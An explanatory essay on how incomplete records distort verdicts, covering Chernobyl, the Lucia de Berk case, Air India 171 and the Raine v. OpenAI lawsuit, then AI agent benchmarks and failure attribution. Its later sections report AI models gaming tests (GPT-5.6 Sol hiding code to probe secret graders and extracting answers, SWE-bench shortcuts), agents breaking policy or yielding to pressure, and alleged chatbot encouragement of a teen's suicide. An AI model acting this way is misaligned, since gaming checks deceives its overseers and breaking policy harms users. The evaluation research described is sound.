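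Salvador, Monteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of Spontaneous Reports of Adverse Drug Reactions*, studied all 425 valid reports that a regional centre in Portugal received in just under three years. Only 34.8 per cent listed other medicines, and 6.8 per cent included test results or other documentation of the diagnosis. They classed 22.4 per cent of the reports as well documented, but only about one in six of these included test results or other documentation of the diagnosis.

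It is unclear whether people report serious reactions more carefully. In Portugal, reports of serious reactions were less likely to be complete, but an earlier French study found they were more likely to be. Dedefo and colleagues found that serious reports were more complete in every database except Canada's.

Structured forms do not guarantee complete reports. In Portugal, reports sent by e-mail were more likely to be complete than those submitted on the official online form. Salvador and colleagues suggest changing which fields the form requires, but warn that a longer form might discourage busy doctors from reporting.

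### What more reviewers can add

Several independent reviewers can reduce the part of the disagreement that comes from individual habits and lapses. If one reviewer's rating has reliability r, and the reviewers' errors are independent, the average of k reviewers has this reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Reliability of one reviewer | Two reviewers | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
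| 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The top row uses Kobewka and colleagues' figure for a single reviewer, and the bottom row treats Hogan and colleagues' kappa as a reliability. The middle row uses a typical value from Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, whose reviewers had a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.3 on both the five-point and the continuous scale. Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability requires at least five reviewers per record, which fits the bottom row, but the other two rows would need more. Kobewka and colleagues report a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, but the formula gives only 0.39, so they may have calculated it differently.

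The structured form that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used also made doctors evaluate particular parts of the notes before giving an overall verdict, so a reviewer was less likely to skip the drug chart. Separate questions about injury, causation and preventability show where reviewers disagree, which varies between studies. In the Canadian study that de Vries and colleagues include, kappa was 0.45 for causation and 0.69 for preventability, the reverse of the pattern in Maastricht.

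Neither remedy can correct an error that comes from the record itself. Suppose reviewers estimate the probability that a death was preventable, and a missing page shifts all their estimates in the same direction by a typical 10 percentage points. Each reviewer also has an independent error of typically 20 points. The typical error of the average is then:

√(10² + 20²/k)

This is about 22 points for one reviewer and 13 for five. With a thousand reviewers it is still 10, although their average would be almost perfectly reliable. Flawless reasoning would not remove this limit. In the infusion pump example, reviewers who reasoned perfectly from the clerk's unreliable copy would all reach the same probability, so averaging their answers would not improve on any one of them.

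### The explosion on the USS Iowa

An explosion on the American battleship USS Iowa in 1989 killed 47 sailors. The Navy concluded that one of them, Gunner's Mate Clayton Hartwig, had caused it deliberately in order to kill himself. That conclusion rested mainly on an FBI "equivocal death analysis", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from what the person left behind and what others say about them.

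The House Armed Services Committee asked for a second opinion, and the American Psychological Association organised a review by 12 psychologists. The committee was highly critical of both the FBI's analysis and the Navy's conclusion, partly because of what the psychologists wrote, according to Poythress, Otto and colleagues (1993) in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident*.

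The psychologists did not agree on an alternative account of Hartwig. In *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel*, Otto, Poythress and colleagues (1993) found that the psychologists' reports varied considerably and agreed only on broad categories. They concluded that nobody had established the reliability or validity of such reconstructions, and urged clinicians to use them cautiously.

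Asking more psychologists might have given a steadier average opinion of Hartwig's state of mind, but evidence about his life could not have shown them how the gun's propellant behaved. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories later found that ramming the bags of powder into the gun too fast and too far could ignite them, so the explosion could have been an accident. In October 1991 the Navy said it could not establish the cause and had no clear proof that Hartwig was responsible, so nobody can check which of the psychologists was closest to the truth.

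## Investigations reopened with fuller records, and disputes over excerpts

The Navy gave up its verdict on the USS Iowa without finding another. Official bodies did reach new verdicts on the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and on the murder convictions of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse. Both cases left enough documents to check which facts were new and how much of the change they explain.

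### The Soviet account of Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could power the pumps until the diesel generators started.

Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 foreign experts in Vienna. A Soviet government commission had sent a 382-page analysis and a 67-page summary ahead of the meeting. The Los Angeles Times (1986) obtained the summary, which blamed the staff for departing from the test plan in their hurry to finish.

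The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote its own report in the week after the meeting. In that report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, the group called errors and violations of procedure the major factors and added that features of the reactor had amplified their effects.

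INSAG had little information beyond what the Soviet experts gave it. It later acknowledged that it had lacked the evidence to examine whether the plant's rules suited the reactor. Its members knew other explanations were possible, but they found the Soviet one plausible and did not try to construct an alternative.

The dispute that followed depends on two features of the reactor. The first is that its cooling water boiled inside the core. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so when steam replaces water, the reaction can speed up and produce more steam. INSAG knew about this effect, called a positive void coefficient, in 1986.

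INSAG did not know about the second feature, a fault in the control rods, which operators lower to slow the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown, which lowers all the rods at once, could therefore begin by increasing the power.

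### What the 1992 revision changed

INSAG revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which includes two later Soviet reports as annexes. The most important new fact was the fault in the rods, which engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised to change the design, but never did.

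Some outside analysts had come close to identifying the fault on their own. They had difficulty reproducing the published rise in power from the Vienna data, so they looked for an additional mechanism and proposed that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect in 1987.

The papers for the IAEA in Vienna selectively left out known design defects. A Soviet commission chaired by the engineer Nikolai Steinberg, whose report is the first annex, found that several reports to the government's investigators had described these defects by early June 1986.

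Other new facts concerned what the staff had done and whether any rule forbade it:

| Event | INSAG in 1986 | INSAG in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, although one should have |
| Staff switched off the emergency core cooling | Violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; it did not affect the accident |
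| Power fell to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Cause unknown |
| Staff blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Staff left too few rods in the core | Violation | Violation, but they probably did not know the number and did not understand the danger |

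The fourth row shows how much one missing fact can change a judgement of cause. When INSAG assumed that shutting down the reactor was safe, the staff seemed to have disabled a device that would have prevented the disaster. Once INSAG knew about the rods, it seemed that the device could also have set off the explosion.

INSAG revised its conclusions less than its account of the facts. It gave more weight to the design of the control rods and safety systems, and to the poor information available in the control room. It now thought lowering the rods had probably been decisive. It also extended its criticism to the designers and regulators of the whole Soviet nuclear industry.

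INSAG said it was not retracting INSAG-1. It still considered human error a major element of the accident and called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". They had changed the test on the spot, although they knew that the reactor was not in the planned condition. They had also raised so many control rods that an emergency shutdown would have been compromised even with a sound rod design. INSAG also kept its earlier view that the shutdown system was too slow.

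INSAG's new statements about the rules are corrections, because documents can show whether a rule existed. How much blame to shift from the operators to the designers is still a matter of judgement.

INSAG also doubted that anyone would ever know for certain what started the power surge. It thought it did not matter whether the rods were the final step, since a defect that could have caused the accident had to be removed anyway. This is sensible for engineers who have to make the remaining reactors safe, but less satisfactory for the people whom a court had punished for causing the explosion.

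### Dyatlov's objection

Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room on the night of the accident, where he received severe burns and a very large dose of radiation. The Soviet authorities held him in prison from December 1986 to October 1990. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that INSAG's revision was still wrong and still blamed the staff.

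Dyatlov disagreed mainly about the order of events. In the 1986 account, power was already rising when the staff tried to shut the reactor down. Dyatlov wrote that they pressed the shutdown button calmly, because the work was finished, and that the alarms for excessive power came three seconds later. He thought the shutdown caused the explosion. By calling the shutdown a probable contributory factor, INSAG implied that something else had started the surge, and no investigation had found what it was.

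In the second annex to INSAG-7, a group that included the reactor's designers objected that no model reproduced such a fast surge. Dyatlov replied that the plant's recorder logged times in whole seconds, so the interval could have been almost four seconds.

The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and the staff had unknowingly let the number fall to eight. He also estimated that the seven missing rods added 0.14 per cent to the effect of steam on the reaction, which was already 2.5 to 3 per cent because of the design and the age of the fuel. The staff's mistake would then account for only about 5 per cent of the total. But his figure covers only the effect of steam. Raising the rods so far also put them where their design fault did the most harm.

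Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Steinberg supported him on the timing. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor was under automatic control, with no emergency signals, until the operator pressed the button. He also said that calculations by a separate design bureau showed the pumps running steadily until the surge, which rules out one of the other triggers INSAG had left open.

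Steinberg's commission had unusually direct evidence in the plant's recordings and operating logs. The institutes responsible for the reactor's design refused to provide them, but the commission found them in the criminal case file, which was radioactive and stored in a separate room at the Soviet Supreme Court.

Steinberg's commission still concluded that the staff's erroneous actions had initiated the accident, and that the design had made the consequences disproportionately disastrous. Dyatlov's physical arguments do not fully address INSAG's criticism of the improvised test, although he maintained that the rules allowed the lower power and that he chose it because it was sufficient.

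Both views may be right about cause. The shutdown would probably not have caused a surge if the rods had been properly designed, and the faulty design might have done no harm that night if more rods had been in the core. The design and the shortage of rods in the core would then both pass the "but for" test. INSAG and Dyatlov disagree mainly about what it was fair to expect of operators who did not know about the fault.

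### What the medical experts in the de Berk case had seen

A court in The Hague convicted Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders in March 2003. An appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven in June 2004, and she received a life sentence. Prosecutors had alleged 13 murders, according to a timeline in de Volkskrant (2008).

The case against de Berk began with the death of a baby girl at the Juliana Children's Hospital on 4 September 2001. Ton Derksen, an emeritus professor of philosophy, wrote a book arguing that the courts had made a mistake, and asked for an official review. In *Rapport van het driemanschap in de zaak tegen mevrouw de B*, Grimbergen, Groenhuijsen and Vogelzang (2007) set out what the police and prosecutors had given the experts. Their terms of reference did not allow them to assess the judges' decisions or say whether de Berk was guilty.

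They found no sign that the medical experts had received false information, but several had started with incomplete records:

| Expert | Material at first | Material later | Change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visser, paediatrician | Extracts from selected files, then incomplete files | Complete medical records | Revised his view of one death, against de Berk |
| Vulto, hospital pharmacist | Part of one child's file | All documents about that death | None |
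| De Wolff, toxicologist | Post-mortem and laboratory reports on the baby | Her medical file and, after the convictions, another autopsy report | None |
| Uges, toxicologist | Fluid from the baby's eye, to measure potassium | More of the file | None reported; his result had been inconclusive |

Up to October 2007, only one of these four changed his mind, and he became more suspicious of de Berk. A court later acquitted her of everything, so the fuller record probably made his judgement less accurate. The case is nonetheless often remembered as one in which doctors saw the full records and changed their minds.

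Visser's testimony also shows that a partial record can seem complete. When he gave his conclusions to the police in October 2001, he had the impression that he had seen everything he needed, and he did not ask for more. He concluded that he had probably been missing some files only when the complete set arrived more than two years later.

De Wolff was more cautious, writing in 2002 that he would need the baby's entire medical file to give a more definite opinion on whether she had been poisoned. He received the file for the appeal, but told the panel that he had never seen the report of an autopsy the hospital had performed on the day of her death. The report described her heart as moderately dilated. The appeal court had found that digoxin, a heart drug, had killed her by making the heart muscle contract, and a contracted heart would have fitted such a poisoning better. De Wolff read the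 report and did not change his opinion.

### Two readings of the same measurement

The verdict on the baby depended on how much digoxin had been in her blood when she died. Doctors had prescribed the drug for her earlier but had stopped well before her death. According to de Wolff, a normal level during treatment is about 1 to 2 micrograms per litre, and signs of poisoning can appear above 2.5. Laboratories tested blood from gauze collected at the forensic autopsy, about two days after she died:

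| Type of test | Results, in micrograms per litre |
|---|---|
| Older tests, which also detect substances similar to digoxin | 22 and 25 |
| Newer tests, which detect only digoxin | 7 and 7.4 |

All four digoxin results are above the normal range. But after death, digoxin moves from the body's tissues into the blood, so a measurement taken then can be much higher than the level in life. A 1989 study by Gideon Koren, a toxicologist in Toronto, and his colleagues found an average rise of 5.1 in 27 children who had taken the drug.

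Derksen subtracted 5.1 from the newer results, which leaves about 2, a level that de Wolff would not call poisonous. De Wolff objected that Koren's team had used an older type of test, so the correction applied only to the older results. Subtracting 5.1 from those leaves about 17 or 20, far above the threshold. De Wolff also argued that the levels in the baby's organs were too low for much digoxin to have moved into her blood.

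When the panel asked Koren himself, he replied that the baby's level before death had probably been between 1 and 3, and that treating the measurement as proof of poisoning was wrong and rather shocking. Only 0.4 per cent of the digoxin in a body is in the blood, so the blood level can rise greatly if a small amount moves out of the tissues. Nobody had measured the digoxin in the muscles, which hold most of it.

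Grimbergen and colleagues concluded that there was a relevant scientific disagreement and that the investigation and prosecution had not taken it into account, but they did not decide who was right. They did not blame the prosecutors for this omission, because the defence had proposed de Wolff as an expert and had accepted at the appeal that the baby had died of digoxin poisoning.

The record was also incomplete when the appeal court gave its verdict. The 7.4 figure came from a Strasbourg laboratory, whose report is dated four days after the judgment. Both sides had agreed not to wait for it. The Dutch forensic expert who received the report kept it for two years because he considered the case closed. When he sent it on, he believed it supported the conviction.

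It agreed closely with the earlier result of 7. The panel's report differed mainly in its interpretation of the blood test, not in the number. An expert who had received every page but shared de Wolff's assumptions would have reached the same verdict.

### How the convictions fell

The advocate general, who advises the Supreme Court's judges, had further research done. By April 2008 the research had cast doubt on the poisoning, and therefore on the whole conviction, according to Skipr's *Chronologisch overzicht zaak Lucia de B*. The Supreme Court reopened the case that October.

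Dutch law required a new fact to reopen a conviction, and the court accepted a new expert interpretation of existing evidence as one. De Volkskrant (2008) pointed out that a disagreement between experts could therefore be enough. The other alleged crimes also had to be reconsidered, because the courts had relied on the proof of the baby's murder when judging them.

The appeal court in Arnhem could still acquit de Berk or impose another life sentence, as van Dongen (2008) reported in *Vrijspraak voor Lucia nog niet zeker*. In March 2010 the prosecutor asked the court to acquit her of all the killings and attempted killings. The court did so in April, and found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010). The head of the prosecution service apologised and said that prosecutors had acted in good faith but had relied on experts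 who proved mistaken, according to The Independent's *Apology for nurse jailed for murdering seven patients*.

The formal reason for reopening the case was therefore medical. But statistics had played a large part in creating the suspicion, and Häggström writes in *Fallet Lucia* that the original verdicts rested partly on statistical arguments.

Hospital staff had noticed that de Berk was often present when patients died or needed resuscitation. The hospital listed the deaths and the resuscitations that had raised doubts during the previous two years, and she had been present at all of them. It also gave the police a list of every death on every ward from 1996 to 2001, but they concentrated on her ward during her time there. The panel thought this focus reasonable at first, but criticised the police for keeping to it when they found no direct evidence.

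Henk Elffers, a law professor, calculated whether chance could explain her presence. The police wanted his first report only to decide whether to assign more detectives, yet prosecutors later urged the court to use his work as evidence. The panel found that his data lacked clear definitions of a shift, a resuscitation and the time of an incident. He had defined an incident as a resuscitation, successful or not, but at a second hospital he counted only deaths. In five of those six deaths, the file showed no attempt to resuscitate the patient.

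In his third report, Elffers left out one incident because prosecutors had not charged de Berk with it. Their suspicions therefore influenced the data meant to test them. The panel did not examine whether his calculations were otherwise sound.

The reversal cannot be credited separately to medicine and statistics, because the medical opinions already contained a statistical argument. Visser had told the hospital that each child, taken alone, could have died naturally, but that the cases together could not be right. He was judging the number of deaths as well as their medical causes. Once the baby's poisoning came into doubt, there was much less reason to find the other deaths suspicious.

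### The cockpit exchange on Air India flight 171

Air India flight 171 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau stated in its preliminary report a month later that the two switches controlling fuel to the engines had moved to "cutoff" one second apart, just after take-off. They moved back about 10 and 14 seconds after the first had moved, too late for the engines to recover.

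The bureau paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit voice recorder, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not. It did not quote the pilots' words, identify the speakers or publish the rest of the conversation.

Many commentators concluded that one of the pilots had moved the switches, and some suggested he had done so deliberately. American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that it was the captain.

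Indian pilots' associations objected that the bureau had invited speculation about suicide by releasing a fragment, and wanted it to give more attention to technical causes. The preliminary report mentioned a 2018 notice from the American aviation regulator warning that the locking mechanism on similar switches could be disengaged. Air India had not carried out the recommended but optional inspection. After the crash, it checked the locks on its Boeing 787s and found no problems. The head of the American accident investigation agency called the press reports premature and speculative. In November 2025, a judge of India's Supreme Court told the captain's father that nobody could blame his son based on the preliminary report.

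The exchange is compatible with several explanations. A pilot who had moved the switches deliberately might deny it, as might one who had moved them by mistake without noticing. If something other than a pilot had moved the switches or changed their recorded position, one pilot might see the change and ask about it, and the other would truthfully deny having done it. The speakers' identities, the exact wording and timing, and any sound of the switches moving could help distinguish these explanations. By the end of November 2025, the bureau had published neither a transcript nor a final report.

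### The chats in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The complaint contains excerpts from those conversations, which the parents say show the chatbot discussing methods of suicide with Adam, discouraging him from letting his family notice his plans, and offering to help him write a farewell note. The parents argue that the product's design contributed to his death.

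In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said the excerpts were selective and needed more context. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public could not check either side's selection. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had no explanation for what ChatGPT had said in Adam's last hours.

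Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate. ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times and also offered to draft a note. A reader would need to see the messages in sequence to know whether the recommendations became rarer as the danger grew and what Adam had written just before each reply.

The complete transcripts can establish what the chatbot wrote, but not what Adam would have done if it had answered differently or if he had never used it. When OpenAI filed its response, no court had decided whether ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

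### What a reader could have noticed

INSAG warned in 1986 that it would be surprised if its Chernobyl report proved correct in every detail. It also said that much of its account from 01:19 onwards came from Soviet calculations. The explosion followed less than five minutes later, so the account of the most important minutes relied heavily on a model supplied by the Soviet Union, which had an interest in the findings.

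In Vienna, the Soviet experts also described changes to all reactors of the Chernobyl type. If the staff's violations had been almost the whole explanation, the obvious remedy would have been better training and discipline. A careful reader might have noticed this mismatch, which Steinberg's commission later pointed out. It did not prove that the rods were faulty, but it was a reason to ask what the changes were meant to fix.

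In the de Berk case, the experts' own reports contained signs that their records were incomplete. De Wolff had asked for the medical file, and Vulto listed a partial copy of the patient's file among his materials. Anyone reading the list of suspicious incidents could also have asked who compiled it and whether that person already knew when de Berk had been on duty.

Readers could see that the Air India material was a paraphrase without named speakers, and that one side's lawyers had chosen the excerpts in the Raine complaint. The weight of such an excerpt depends on how someone found it and what else the record contains, as it does for the single suspicious step from an AI agent's log.

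These signs are easier to recognise after a verdict has been overturned, and hindsight bias may make them seem more obvious than they were. They may also be common in cases where the verdict was right. If experts had worked from partial files in nine out of ten overturned convictions, this would be a useful warning sign if the same were true of only one in ten sound convictions, but not if it were true of nine in ten. Studying famous reversals gives only the rate for overturned convictions.

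Reopening a case also takes luck and persistence. De Berk had Derksen, who wrote a book about her case. Steinberg had his agency's support and permission to use a court's radioactive archive. Without such help, a wrong verdict may never be discovered, while a fuller record that confirms the first verdict is rarely reported. Chernobyl and the de Berk case can therefore show how verdicts go wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would have to reopen a random sample of closed cases, including ones nobody doubted.

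## AI agents judged by their scores and by their logs

People who test AI agents can come close to repeating a past event, which investigators of the Chernobyl accident or a patient's death cannot do. If the testers have kept the logs, they can review every run, including the ones nobody doubted, and sometimes repeat a run with one step changed. But most agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents, produce only a score, the share of tasks the agent passed.

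### What people conclude from a score

Companies use such scores when deciding whether to release or deploy an agent. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and compared them with evaluators' reports. They argue that these decisions depend on three inferences that a pass rate alone cannot support.

A high score may not show the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, some agents found a later version of the code in the project's stored history and used it as a shortcut, which a programmer fixing a new bug could not do. Scores can also be too low. On HCAST, another set of tasks, a scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent.

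The maintainers of the software in SWE-bench would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, partly because the code was hard to read or did not follow the project's standards. So when people infer from a score that an agent's ability will be useful outside the test, they may overestimate it.

A capable agent can be unsafe to use, though people assume otherwise. In a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy while managing code and online shops, nearly 40 per cent of the successful runs broke the policy.

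In all these cases, the agent could have passed for a good reason or a bad one, and an evaluator has to read the log to find out which.

### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried log analysis on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test from the company Sierra. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a flight. The agent being tested talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The grader compares the result with an answer key.

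The score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. This is a strict measure, because an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has only a 33 per cent chance of passing all five.

The researchers had logs from 13 models on 50 tasks. They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5 per cent across all agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. A task may be flawed if a strong agent fails it and a weaker one passes.

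The researchers used these logs to develop a rubric, a set of written steps for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault. A judge using it checks whether the agent obeyed the policy and did what the customer asked. If it did both, the judge looks for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or database, or instructions with more than one reasonable meaning. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric and had to cite evidence from the log. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

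They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation the policy did not allow, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors, such as a passenger whose name did not match the booking. Without these 25 tasks, the average score of the 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

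Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. The logs and answer keys show that the removed tasks were faulty, but the higher average after their removal does not add to that evidence. The two averages imply that agents scored only 1.6 per cent on the removed tasks, and removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always fail, sound or faulty, would have nearly doubled the average.

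Removing tasks changes the test as well as the verdict. The 40.0 per cent is a score on the 25 remaining tasks, and nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the 25 that were removed. Their average on all 50 would be 20 per cent if they had failed every repaired task and 70 per cent if they had passed every one. Eight of the nine contradictions with the policy concerned cancellations or compensation certificates, so the shorter test may also measure less well how agents handle those requests.

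The rubric also applied only to failed runs, so the judges could find unfair failures but not unfair passes. Their findings were therefore likely to raise the score.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs also showed a difference between them. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know that, because real customers also ask for exceptions.

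### How well the AI judges read the logs

After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues found that researchers at Amazon had already checked the same tasks by hand. Kirgis and colleagues' own hand check flagged 25 tasks, and we can use the published counts to compare it with the results from the Amazon team and the two AI judges.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged, out of 50 | Of these, also flagged in the hand check | Kappa with the hand check |
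|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.44 |

The AI judges missed very few of the faulty tasks but also flagged many that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine of these sound tasks and GPT-5 flagged 12. An evaluator who deleted every task GPT-5 flagged would have had 15 left.

The hand check came after the AI judges' verdicts and may have been influenced by them, which would make the judges look better than they were. The Amazon team's list is a more independent standard. GPT-5 flagged 22 of the 24 tasks on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24, so they do seem able to find faulty tasks. But the rubric was based partly on logs from these same tasks, so the judges might do worse on a new benchmark.

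It is unclear whether the AI judges knew the result of each run. In their main account, Kirgis and colleagues say they withheld it, but their published rubric starts with a check of whether the run had failed. Knowing the result could bias AI judges, as it does human reviewers.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different figures:

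| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

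An invented example shows why the counting rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three without cheating and passes four by cheating. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those four runs are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent. These tasks are therefore longer than the horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and shorter than it under the third, in which case there may be few longer tasks from which to estimate it.

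An evaluator cannot decide which figure to use from the score alone. An automatic grader that the model had fooled would record a pass, so without the logs the evaluator would have only the largest figure and would not know that there were others to choose from.

The logs show where METR detected cheating, but not what the model would have done otherwise. Counting those runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have, or that the method does not matter. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the other runs, although a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

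METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. This estimate seems the best of the three for predicting honest work, but it is not a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

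METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its intervals are normally narrower, such as the range of 75 to 350 minutes it gave for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on further summaries, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

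### Finding the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails, its developer needs to know what to fix. Finding this out is particularly hard in a multi-agent system, where several language-model agents take turns, each with its own role, such as browsing the web or writing code.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the cause of a failure from the log. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is a version of the "but for" test. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 systems to create the Who&When dataset. Each was at first unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, which they settled by discussion.

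GPT-4o then read the logs in three ways. It received the whole log at once, or received one step at a time and stopped when it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. These are averages over the two types of system in the dataset, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| How GPT-4o read the log | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
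|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| By halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report best accuracies of 53.5 per cent for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, but no single method achieved both. When GPT-4o saw more of the log at once, it became better at naming the agent but worse at naming the step. They argue that choosing between agents requires comparing what all of them did, whereas language models struggle to find one detail in a long text.

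In the longer runs, GPT-4o's answer was within five steps of the labelled error 43 per cent of the time when it read the whole log, compared with 34 per cent when it read one step at a time. But on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

A later study, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), labelled 220 failures from three systems and had a different result. Showing the whole log was best for naming the step as well, with 28 per cent correct, compared with 17 per cent when the log was shown one step at a time. The researchers suspect that their logs were so long that the step-by-step reader, which accumulates text as it goes, had too much to process near the end. The best amount to show at once may therefore depend on the log.

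Newer models have not solved the problem by themselves. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three 2026 models the whole Who&When logs, and the models named the right step in only 15 to 18 per cent of cases. The researchers' own method named the right agent in up to 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in up to 52.7 per cent.

DeFA divides a long log into segments. The model reads one segment in full, with summaries of the others for context. It records which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how each suspicious step affected the outcome. In one failed run, an agent correctly retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked a film in the table, and at step 19 the system answered five films instead of six. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human experts had.

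### Disagreement about the right answer

These accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, and experts who read the same complete log often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

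In and colleagues argue that language models seem bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accept only one answer. When they ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, every model they tested matched the ranking much better than chance. Their criticism of the answer keys is fair, but a model that reproduces the opinions of three experts who disagreed has not necessarily found what caused the failure.

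Definitions can also determine which agent gets the blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until that agent missed the error.

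A developer can test a judgement about which step caused a failure by changing that step and running the system again. When Chen and colleagues did this, accuracy in naming the step rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The gain may be small partly because agents do not behave identically each time, so a success after the change could be luck.

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion about what caused a failure by causing it themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers did this for the dataset Who&When Pro. They planted an error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the planted step up to 80.3 per cent of the time.

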